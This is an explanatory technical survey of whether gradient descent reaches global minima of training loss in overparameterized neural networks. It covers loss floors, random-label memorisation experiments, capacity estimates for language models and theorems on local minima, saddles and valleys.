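# Whether gradient descent reaches global minima of training loss in overparameterized networks

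## Training loss, its lowest value and gradient descent

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs match the desired ones on a set of examples. Nearly all training uses gradient descent or a close variant. The method calculates how the error would change with each weight, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest, and repeats. It uses only the slope at the current weights, so its design doesn't guarantee that it will reach the lowest error the network can achieve. But when a network has more weights than training examples, gradient descent very often reaches that error or comes close. Researchers noticed something similar in the 1980s and can still only partly explain it.

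### The loss and the steps that lower it

Sun (2020), in *Optimization for deep learning*, writes the standard network as matrix multiplications alternating with a non-linear function. With three layers it is f(x; θ) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)), where x is the input, each W is a matrix of weights, φ is a simple non-linear function applied to each entry separately, and θ is all the weights together. Training varies θ while the examples stay fixed, whereas a user of the finished network keeps θ fixed and varies x.

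Given n examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, the training loss is the average error over them:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

For numerical outputs, ℓ is usually the squared difference. For classification, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Cross-entropy is measured in nats, and its value on an example is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. The population loss is the same average over the whole distribution the examples come from. Nobody can compute it exactly for real data, so practitioners estimate it on examples kept out of training.

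Gradient descent replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss in every weight and η is the step size, or learning rate. The more sharply the loss curves, the smaller η must be. For a single weight w with loss (β/2)w², the slope is βw, so one step turns w into (1 − ηβ)w. The weight shrinks towards the minimum at zero only if η is below 2/β; above that value, each step overshoots by more than the last. The classical theorem that Sun cites has the same threshold. If the gradient never changes by more than β times the distance moved, and the step size is below 2/β, then any point at which the weights settle is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This guarantee is limited because no single β holds for a neural network over all possible weights, the weights may still run off to infinity, and a stationary point can still have a high loss. Stronger guarantees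 need extra structure, which the proofs for very wide networks get from the neural tangent kernel, a matrix built from the gradients of the network's outputs.

Computing the full gradient takes a pass over every example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes it on a minibatch, a small subset of the examples, and updates the weights before moving to the next subset. Fleuret shows in *Stochastic gradient descent* that the code change is little more than moving the update inside the loop over batches. Each step takes less computation but is noisier, and the noise can sometimes move the weights out of a shallow dip in the loss. Adam gives each weight its own step size, based on running averages of that weight's recent gradients. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) class it among the adaptive learning-rate methods in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

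### Why a downhill method might fail

A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every stationary point of a convex loss is a global minimum, meaning that no other setting of the weights gives a lower loss, so a method that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a higher value. A non-convex loss can have stationary points where such a method does get stuck. The chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the curve x·cos(πx) between −1 and 2 as an example. Its global minimum lies near x = 1.1, at a height of about −1.05, and a second dip near x = −0.3 reaches only −0.18. Gradient descent with small steps, started anywhere to the left of about 0.27, ends in the shallow dip, which is a bad local minimum because no small change improves it although a lower value exists elsewhere.

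The other hazard is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The surface x² − y² has one at the origin. Gradient descent started exactly on the line y = 0 converges to the origin, but any small displacement in y grows, slowly at first, and carries it away. A stationary point is a local minimum if the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives are all positive, because the loss then curves upwards in every direction, and a saddle if some are positive and some negative.

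The loss of a network with hidden layers is not convex because of a symmetry. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of d units gives d! equivalent versions of any solution. If the loss were convex, averaging the weights of a good solution and its swapped version would give a loss no higher than theirs. But averaging makes the two swapped units identical, so the network in effect loses one of them and generally fits the data worse.

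Even a network without hidden layers can have bad local minima. In *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, Sontag and Sussmann constructed a training set of 125 binary examples for a network with four weights and a threshold, and showed that its squared error has a local minimum that is not global. The network has only five adjustable numbers for 125 examples, which may matter. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made gradient training of multilayer networks popular, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) acknowledged that the method might stop at a local minimum, but reported that over many tasks it very rarely stopped at one much worse than the global minimum. They had met the problem only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They explained this by saying that extra connections add dimensions to the space of weights,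 and that these dimensions provide paths around the barriers, but they gave no proof.

Forty years later, Min, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) describe much the same puzzle for deep networks in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*. The loss has many stationary points above the global minimum where training might be expected to stop, but gradient descent from a proper random start generally avoids them and reaches a global minimum.

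### How low the loss can go

Whether a run has reached the minimum depends on where the minimum is, and this differs with the loss and the data.

The simplest case is squared loss with no repeated inputs. A network is overparameterized if it has enough parameters to fit any labels on the given training set. Some setting of its weights then reproduces every label, so the lowest loss is exactly zero. Fitting every example this way, exactly or with negligible error, is called interpolating the data. Common image networks can fit even random labels. Overparameterization is often defined as having more parameters than examples, which is a fair guide when each label is a single number. This definition is misleading for language models, which must produce a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabulary. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with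 k parameters and a vocabulary of ω tokens can match arbitrary next-token distributions exactly on at most k/(ω − 1) contexts, because each distribution has ω − 1 independent probabilities. With a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 20,000 contexts, so having far more parameters than examples does not guarantee that a model can fit them. The bound does not limit what such a model can learn from real text, which is far from arbitrary.

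Cross-entropy loss can have no global minimum, even when every input has a single label. With one weight w and one example, for instance, the loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) is 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10, but it is not zero at any finite w. Soudry and colleagues prove the general version for linear classifiers on data that some linear rule separates perfectly. Moving the weights in the direction of that rule lowers the loss on every example, whatever the current weights are, so the gradient is never zero. Gradient descent with a small enough step still drives the loss towards zero, at a rate of about 1/t after t steps, while the size of the weights grows like the logarithm of t. When people speak of reaching a global minimum in this case, they mean that the loss gets arbitrarily close to zero.

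The lowest possible training loss is above zero when identical inputs have different labels. For example, if an input appears twice, labelled 0 once and 1 once, the average squared loss over the two copies is at least 0.25, because the best single prediction is 0.5. Such conflicts are common in language data. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which different sentences continue with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother".

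Suppose a context occurs ten times in the training set, followed by token A seven times and by token B three times, and suppose for now that the vocabulary holds only these two. A network that gives A the probability p has an average loss on this context of

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.250 + 0.361, or about 0.61 nats. Any other p gives a higher loss, such as 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. Extra capacity can't reduce the loss below 0.61, because the network receives the same input all ten times and has to give the same answer. This minimum is the entropy of the observed frequencies. In general, as Thrampoulidis writes it, the cross-entropy is the entropy of the data plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the observed ones and is never negative. The lowest possible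 loss for a whole training set is the average of these entropies over its contexts, each weighted by how often it occurs.

With two tokens, the network can reach the floor at finite weights. It only has to score A higher than B by ln(7/3), about 0.85, before the last step, which turns scores into probabilities. If we add a token C that never follows this context, the floor stays at 0.61, but finite weights can no longer reach it because the last step gives every token a probability above zero. If C has a probability of 1 per cent, the loss is at least 0.62, and it approaches 0.61 only as C's score falls without limit. Thrampoulidis states that the loss can approach the floor only if the weights can match the log-odds among the tokens that do follow each context and lower the scores of all the others without changing those odds. His proofs concern a model that trains only its last layer. *Implicit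 Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) extends the result to a model whose representation of each context can also vary freely, and there too no finite scores reach the floor.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say a network "fits its training data perfectly" may mean that it classifies every training example correctly, that its training loss is near zero, or that it has reached a global minimum of either the training loss or the population loss. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

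Correct classification requires only that the right label get the highest probability. With ten classes, a network that always gives the right label a probability of 0.3 and each of the others less than 0.1 makes no errors, but its cross-entropy loss is still 1.2 nats per example. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three types on seven image data sets, continued long after the training error reached zero, and measured what changed inside the networks while the loss was still falling. They counted the error as zero once accuracy reached 99.9 per cent, or 99.6 per cent on the large ImageNet collection, because mislabelled and inconsistent images sometimes prevent a complete fit. They also used weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero and so prevents cross-entropy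 from driving them to infinity, however long training lasts.

Papyan and colleagues start their "terminal phase of training" when the training error reaches zero. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) credits them with discovering what happens in that phase, but defines the phase as starting when the training *loss* reaches zero, which never happens under cross-entropy.

Near-zero loss implies near-minimal loss, since neither squared loss nor cross-entropy can be negative. But a minimal loss need not be near zero. In the example of A and B, a network at its global minimum has a loss of 0.61 and guesses the next token wrongly three times in ten. A loss well above zero is therefore not evidence of failure unless the lowest achievable loss is known. A flat loss curve is also inconclusive. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, tracked the weights of networks whose loss had apparently converged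 and found them still travelling long distances through flat regions. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, start from recent results showing that weights under SGD often oscillate indefinitely. It is safer to ask whether the loss has reached its lowest value than whether the weights have stopped moving.

The training and population losses can also have different minima. Suppose A follows a context 70% of the time and B follows it 30% of the time, but the context occurs only once in the training set, followed by A. The lowest possible training loss on that context is then zero. A network that approaches it by giving A a probability of 0.99 has a population loss on the context of 1.39 nats, more than twice the lowest possible value of 0.61. An overparameterized network has many global minima of the training loss,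 and Soudry and colleagues expect most of them to do badly on new data. Conversely, a run can miss the training minimum in a way that benefits the population loss. In an experiment in *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), a network trained on 8,000 noisy examples stopped at a loss of about 0.082, just under the noise level of 0.09. Further training with ever smaller steps reduced the loss only to about 0.0815, so the large step size was not the reason the network failed to interpolate. The weights had settled at a stationary point above the training minimum. A loss so close to the noise level is roughly what one would expect from a network that had learned the underlying rule and almost none of the noise, which is better for the population loss than fitting the noise.

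### A fixed data set or a stream

All of this assumes a fixed training set that the network sees repeatedly. Papyan and colleagues made 300 or 350 passes through theirs, and one of the small networks of 1986 needed 1,425 passes through 64 inputs. Because the training set is fixed, the training loss is a definite function of the weights with a lowest value, and one can ask whether gradient descent reaches it.

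In single-pass training, which is common for language models, each example is used only once. The question is then whether gradient descent minimises the population loss rather than the loss on a fixed training set. The population loss can only be estimated from samples. Because each minibatch is new, its gradient is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the population loss's gradient, and the loss that engineers record on it before the update estimates the population loss. Memorising an example does not lower the loss on later batches, because the example does not return. The lowest possible population loss is the entropy of the source, which is unknown for human language.

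*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compares networks that reuse a finite data set with networks that receive fresh examples throughout. Their performance on test data was close in realistic image-style settings, though the gap widened with few samples and without data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples). The optimization problems still differ, because a network that reuses its data can fit chance patterns in the sample and reach a training loss far below the lowest possible population loss.

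## Experiments that train networks on random labels

Patterns in real data may make a training set easier to fit. To test whether networks need these patterns, researchers give each training image a label drawn at random from, say, ten classes, keep those labels fixed, and train as usual. An image then carries no information about its label, so the best any network can do on new images is to give each class a probability of 0.1, for a population loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The lowest possible training loss is still zero, as long as no image appears twice with different labels, but a network can approach it only by memorising the examples.

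### The original experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran this experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and on the much larger ImageNet. Besides randomising the labels, they tried shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffling each image differently, and replacing the pixels with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. They trained with SGD, using the same step sizes and other settings as for the true labels. In most of these runs they switched off the regularizers, techniques such as weight decay that discourage a network from fitting its training set too closely.

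The table gives the training accuracies on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network that alternates matrices and non-linear functions.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy on random labels | The same with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 100% |
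| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | failed to converge |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 100% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 99.21% |

The networks scored about 10 per cent on test images, which is chance. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The loss took a while to start falling and then fell quickly. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, but took longer as the share of random ones rose. The networks started to fit shuffled pixels and noise sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images may be easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

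ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, was harder to fit. A larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels, missing some 61,000 images, compared with 99.53 per cent on the true labels without regularizers. Zhang and colleagues hadn't tuned any settings for the random labels and conjectured that tuning would probably allow a perfect fit.

The failure of AlexNet with weight decay is harder to interpret, and the paper does not explain it. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights, so the run was minimising the sum of the training loss and this penalty. Memorising the labels may require weights so large that the added penalty exceeds the reduction in training loss, in which case SGD may have successfully minimised that sum. Or a good fit may have existed under the penalty and SGD failed to find it.

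### Why the existence of a fit does not explain finding it

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network can fit any labels. For any n distinct inputs of d numbers each, a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any n numerical labels exactly. The network computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0),

where all n hidden units share the vector a, and each unit has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ. The proof chooses a so that the n values a·x are all different, sorts the examples by this value, and places one threshold just below each. Unit j is then zero on every example that comes before example j. The output on the lowest example depends only on w₁, the output on the next one only on w₁ and w₂, and so on, so one can solve for the output weights in order.

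For example, suppose the values are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The equations are 0.5w₁ = 1, 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, and 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1. The output weights are therefore 2, −6 and 10.

This construction sorts the data and solves a system of equations, which gradient descent does not do. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent, started from random weights, reaches this solution, another solution or none. Other proofs show that it does reach a solution for very wide networks, under conditions unrelated to this construction.

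The theorem also concerns a different network from those in the experiment. It needs one hidden unit per example, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10, but the MLP with one hidden layer had only 512. The best evidence that this MLP can fit the data almost perfectly is that SGD trained it to do so.

### How the fit depends on width and data

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) studied what memorising networks have in common and how much width and training they need. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, with random labels, and with images of random pixels, using 20 networks per condition that differed only in their random starting weights. Training stopped after 100 epochs (passes through the training set), or earlier if the fit was practically complete, which required, among other things, a mean loss of at most 0.0001 nats.

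All 20 networks in the random-label condition were trained on the same labels, and they came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Attri and Guth measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. It is zero when all the networks predict the same thing. The divergence stayed low with true labels. With random pixels it was close to the level expected if each network picked a class independently, and with random labels it was somewhat lower.

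Swapping hidden units cannot explain these differences, because a swap leaves the network's function unchanged. Gradient descent must have reached solutions that compute different functions, each with a training loss near zero. This suggests that many such solutions exist and that a run doesn't have to find one particular set of weights.

Attri and Guth then did 240 training runs with eight widths and five training sets of 3,125 to 50,000 images. On a log-log plot, the width needed to memorise a training set rose roughly linearly with the number of examples. With the same batch size and step size for every training set, the slope was about 0.4 for random labels, 0.2 to 0.4 for true labels and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels. At a slope of 0.4, doubling the number of examples requires a network about 1.3 times as wide. This network has about 1.7 times as many weights, because the number of weights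 grows roughly as the square of the width.

The time needed for the fit was more surprising. For a network four times the base width, the number of epochs to reach 95 per cent training accuracy on n examples followed

t₉₅(n) = a + b/n.

The constant a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. With random labels, the formula gives about 59 epochs for 3,125 images but only 36 for 50,000. The network therefore needs to see each example fewer times when the training set is larger, even though no example carries information about another's label. Attri and Guth conclude that networks do not learn arbitrary associations independently of one another, but they do not determine the mechanism.

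The formula may have a simpler explanation, which is a fixed delay at the start of training. Attri and Guth used batches of 108 images, so b/n epochs amount to b/108 updates, or about 700 regardless of training set size. The formula therefore also describes a network that needs about 700 updates to get started and then a fixed number of epochs to finish. Zhang and colleagues saw such a delay when training on random labels. If this explanation is right, small training sets need more epochs because each epoch contains fewer updates. In other runs, Attri and Guth increased the batch size and step size in proportion to the data, and the effect persisted for random labels. But larger steps could also shorten the delay, so these runs don't settle whether this explanation is right. Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once, and they offer the formula as a summary of their measurements rather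 than a law. It must fail for large enough training sets, because a network of fixed width cannot memorise an unlimited number of random labels.

When the batch size and step size grew with the data, the same network failed to memorise 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000 images of random pixels within 100 epochs, and several of its training curves were irregular. When the batch size and step size were held constant, it needed fewer epochs to memorise the images as the data grew. The failures therefore probably came from the training settings rather than from too little capacity.

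### Fits that come late or remain incomplete

Other experiments also show that fitting corrupted labels depends on the training settings. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained an MLP with 669,706 weights on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, after corrupting some or all of the labels. In 200 epochs with Adam at a constant learning rate, no run with corrupted labels reached a training accuracy of 99.9 per cent, but some runs with SGD did. The network evidently had enough capacity to fit the labels, and whether it fit them fully depended on the optimizer.

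The type of network may also affect whether training fits random labels. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the random-label test at a constant learning rate with an MLP, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a network that processes sequences step by step). The LSTM did not fit the random labels perfectly. The constant learning rate may be part of the reason, since Zhang and colleagues reduced theirs during training.

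Data augmentation slows the fit far more. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks on random labels while cropping, flipping, recolouring and blending the images afresh at every step. Each altered copy kept its original's random label. The training loss of their CIFAR-10 network showed no progress for about 3,000 epochs, so a run stopped after 2,500 would have looked stuck. The loss then began to fall rapidly, and the network eventually fitted every original image.

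Augmentation also reintroduces a pattern into randomly labeled data, because the augmented copies of an image share a label and the network can learn to treat them alike. Anagnostidis and colleagues removed this pattern by giving each copy its own random label. The task became harder as the number of copies grew, until the network could no longer fit the labels within about 980,000 steps. The experiment doesn't show whether more steps would have helped or whether the network lacked the capacity to fit the labels.

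In ordinary training, many image classifiers never fit all their training labels. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained ViT-B/32, a Transformer image classifier, on ImageNet with true labels, and its training accuracy levelled off near 93 per cent. They suggest that the network may lack the capacity to memorise the whole set. Regularizers could also explain the shortfall. The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues reached a training accuracy of 90.6 to 92.3 per cent on the true ImageNet labels with one or more regularizers, and 99.53 per cent without any.

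A network that stops at 93 per cent accuracy may still have memorised a great deal. Becker and colleagues added an extra layer trained to predict a random label for each image from the network's final features, without letting this task change the features. The layer got about 70 per cent of the random labels right by the end of training. It failed to fit them when it used the features of an untrained network, so the information about individual images must have entered the features while the network was learning the true labels. In a smaller network on another data set, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), weight decay and label smoothing (training towards softened labels) all reduced the layer's accuracy on the random labels.

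### How many examples a network can fit

A perceptron, a single-layer network that classifies by whether a weighted sum is positive, can fit random binary labels on up to two examples per weight when the numbers of examples and weights are both large. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives this exact threshold, and one of one example per weight for a linear model with squared loss. Classification is easier because the output only needs the correct sign.

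No such formula exists for deep networks, so researchers have to find out by training them. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a small sample until it fitted every example, then repeated this from fresh weights with ever larger samples until the network could no longer fit them all. After a failure, they tried three more random starts. They also checked that each run had ended at a minimum by requiring a gradient close to zero, a stable loss, and no negative eigenvalues in the matrix of second derivatives, which would indicate a saddle point.

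The networks often fitted far fewer examples than they had weights, and even fewer when the labels were random. Convolutional networks fitted more examples per weight than MLPs or image Transformers, even with random labels. Having more weights than examples therefore does not guarantee that a network will fit them, even when the outputs are simple class labels.

In one comparison on correctly labelled images, SGD fitted larger samples than full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at each step. At sample sizes that only SGD could fit, a perfect fit must exist, yet full-batch gradient descent ended with errors at what appears to be a bad local minimum. The evidence is not conclusive, because a numerical check could miss a very slight downward slope. With random labels, SGD no longer had an advantage.

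### Language models trained on random strings

The equivalent test for a language model is to train it on random text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style Transformers on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so a string carries 704. To measure how much a model had memorised, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the data using the model's predictions and subtracted this from the total information in the data. The encoded length is the training loss summed over the data and expressed in bits, so memorisation ranges from zero for a model that guesses uniformly to the full 704 bits per string for a model with zero loss.

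Models with enough capacity memorised small data sets completely. As the data grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights, for example, stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings or 2.3 million tokens. This is consistent with the limit in the previous section, by which a model of this size can match arbitrary next-token distributions on at most about 3,400 contexts, because that limit concerns exact matches to distributions spread over the whole vocabulary. In a random string, nearly every context has a single continuation, so the model only has to push the probability of that one token towards 1.

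These networks may be able to memorise more than the plateau suggests. Morris and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the global optimum. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, far below what the weights could hold in principle. The architecture may be unable to use the remaining capacity, or gradient descent may be unable to find weights that use it. On the two largest data sets, the amount memorised was still below the plateau when training ended, and Morris and colleagues expected it to keep rising.

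Other estimates vary widely. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), small Transformers memorised 80 per cent of a set of random associations between pairs of integers and single integers, or 2.9 bits per weight. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per weight in two-layer Transformers trained to give one random label for each four-token input. The tasks and training procedures differed, so bits per weight is best read as a result of the whole set-up rather than a constant of Transformers.

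Song and Ye also measured how training time depends on f, the fraction of this capacity that the data set takes up. The average number of epochs needed for 99 per cent accuracy was close to 12.07 × e^(11.11f) for f between 0.02 and 0.51. By this formula, a data set that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 epochs, and one that fills half of it takes about 3,100. The averages exclude runs that did not reach the target in the time allowed, so they may understate the time needed when f is large. A network with twice the capacity it needs can therefore seem unable to fit its data in a training run of ordinary length.

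### High accuracy and minimal loss

Gradient descent can bring the training loss close to its minimum even when the labels are random, so an explanation of the low loss can't depend on a learnable relation between images and labels. It can do the same when the images are random pixels with no natural structure. Zhang and colleagues inferred that what makes optimization easy must differ from what makes networks work well on new data, because with random labels the optimization stayed easy while test performance fell to chance.

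The experiments do not establish that gradient descent minimises every loss on every network. Most used image classifiers with many more weights than examples, and the failures above came from changes as ordinary as a larger batch or a different optimizer. Random labels are also typical of all possible labellings, so they provide little evidence about particular labellings that might be much harder to fit.

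A network can also have high accuracy without being at an exact minimum of the training loss. When it misclassifies an example, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 0.5, so the example adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the total loss. The MLP with one hidden layer got 330 of its 50,000 random labels wrong, so its average loss was at least 0.0046 nats. The corresponding bound for ImageNet is 0.033 nats. These bounds are small compared with the loss from uniform guessing, which is 2.30 nats on CIFAR-10 and 6.91 on ImageNet. Still, Zhang and colleagues' statement that AlexNet and the MLPs all converged to zero loss on CIFAR-10 cannot be literally true of the runs with errors. Even a loss of 0.0001 nats, the limit in Attri and Guth's stopping rule, is not an exact minimum, because cross-entropy can always get closer to zero but never quite reaches it.

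## What is proven about local minima and saddle points

Gradient descent could reach a global minimum more easily if the loss had no bad local minima, meaning local minima with higher loss than the global minimum. Whether any exist depends on the loss as a function of the weights, not on the training algorithm. Under mild conditions, linear networks (those without a non-linear activation function) provably have none. The results for non-linear networks are weaker, and some show that bad local minima exist.

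### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in sequence, with no non-linear function between them. It can only compute what a single matrix could, so it has little practical use. But its loss is non-convex, as in ordinary networks, because its weights multiply one another.

The smallest case has two weights and one example, with input 1 and label 1:

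L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2

The loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2 has slopes (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ in w₁ and (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁ in w₂. Both slopes are zero on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where every point is a global minimum with zero loss, and at the origin, where the loss is 1/2. There are no other stationary points. The origin is a saddle point because the loss falls as t moves away from zero along the line w₁ = w₂ = t, where it equals (t² − 1)²/2, and rises along w₁ = −w₂ = t, where it equals (t² + 1)²/2. With very small steps, gradient descent converges to the origin only if it starts exactly on the line w₁ = −w₂, which has zero probability for a random start.

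Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum is global in linear networks with one hidden layer and squared loss, under conditions on the data and the widths, and they conjectured the same for deeper linear networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved this for any depth and widths. He assumes that the network has no more outputs than inputs and that certain matrices built from the data have full rank and distinct eigenvalues, which is usually true of real data. Every other stationary point is a saddle. In networks with one hidden layer, the loss curves downwards in at least one direction at every saddle, but deeper networks have some saddles with no such direction, near which the loss falls only through higher-order terms. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) simplifies the proof by showing that each local minimum of the deep network corresponds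 to a local minimum of the single-matrix problem.

Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, extended the result to any convex differentiable loss, including cross-entropy, with no conditions on the data. They require every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. Their proof uses the fact that the loss is a convex function of the product A of all the weight matrices, so a local minimum is global if the gradient with respect to A is zero. At a local minimum, the gradient with respect to each layer's weights is zero, but this is the gradient with respect to A multiplied by the other layers' matrices, so it can be zero even when the gradient with respect to A is not. In that case, one can slightly change how the later matrices act on directions that the earlier layers never output, which leaves A unchanged. Each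 changed set of weights is also a local minimum, so its layer gradients are zero too, and comparing these equations shows that the gradient with respect to A must be zero. The proof requires a differentiable loss, and Laurent and von Brecht give a convex, non-differentiable loss for which even a two-layer linear network has a local minimum that is not global.

Kawaguchi also states his result for deep non-linear networks, but under an assumption that real networks violate. The networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(z, 0) and so are off when their input z is negative. He assumes that every path through the network is on or off at random, independently of the inputs and weights, whereas in a real network the inputs and weights determine which units are on. He then averages over this randomness before computing the loss. The averaged network is linear, so his theorem for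 linear networks applies to it.

### Very wide non-linear networks

For non-linear networks, the positive results mostly concern valleys. A valley is a connected region of weights whose loss lies below some level, and it is bad if the loss inside it can't get arbitrarily close to the lowest value over all weights. If there are no bad valleys, every point has a path towards that value along which the loss never rises.

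A wide last hidden layer removes bad valleys because the last layer's weights alone can then fit the training data. Suppose this hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, and the earlier weights are fixed. The outputs on the training set are then ΨV, where V holds the last layer's weights and each row of Ψ holds the hidden units' values on one example. If the rows are linearly independent, ΨV = Y has a solution for any labels Y. Squared loss is convex in V, so moving V in a straight line to that solution never raises the loss. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) uses this linear system to prove that its class of modified networks has no bad valleys and has infinitely many solutions with zero training error.

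Other results need similar widths:

- *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (2018) requires the last hidden layer to have at least one unit per example and allows any continuous non-linear function. It proves that there are no bad basins, meaning regions above the global minimum from which every way out leads uphill.
- *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) allows the wide layer to come earlier. That layer needs more units than there are training inputs, and the widths must not increase after it. For squared loss, an arbitrarily small change to any weights then gives a point from which a path of non-increasing loss leads to an exact fit.

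These widths are far larger than those ordinarily used. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the wide layer needs about 50,000 units. At that width, the one-hidden-layer network of Zhang and colleagues would have about 118 million weights, nearly 100 times as many as it actually had. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) describes the overparameterization in such theorems as extreme.

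The conditions also depend on the number of training examples, so they give no finite width for the population loss over a continuous distribution. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, instead use an intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent functions that the hidden units can compute. For example, if each unit squares a weighted sum of two inputs, it computes a combination of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², so the dimension is three. A wide enough network has no bad valleys for any data distribution if this dimension is finite. Smooth activation functions that are not polynomials have infinite dimension, and for these some distributions produce bad valleys at every width. Venturi and colleagues also show that these valleys lie at low loss and that wide networks avoid them with high probability.

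### Bad local minima and worst-case hardness

A loss without bad valleys can still have bad local minima. Suppose a network with one input, any number of ReLU units and an output bias is trained on two examples: input 0 with label 0, and input 1 with label 1. If every unit's weighted input plus bias is negative on both examples, all the units are "dead": they output zero, and still do after any small change of the weights. The network then outputs only its output bias. Setting that bias to 0.5 gives the lowest mean squared loss, 0.25, and no small change of the weights or biases reduces it further, although a network with a single active unit could fit both examples exactly.

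There is a path out along which the loss never increases. First, one dead unit's output weight goes to zero, which changes nothing because the unit is off. Then its input weights change until it switches on, which changes nothing because its output weight is zero. Finally, its output weight rises and the constant decreases, and the loss falls steadily to zero. Gradient descent never takes this path because the gradient is zero during the first two stages.

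*On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* constructs a small network with a strict bad minimum, where every small change to the parameters raises the loss. Adding units does not always remove bad minima, though it can open paths of constant loss out of them. Jentzen and Riekert (2024) prove in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* that, for ReLU and any other activation that is constant on some interval, each local minimum of a network reappears in every larger network as a local minimum that computes the same function. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) also note in their overview, *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, that wide networks may have bad local minima under certain assumptions.

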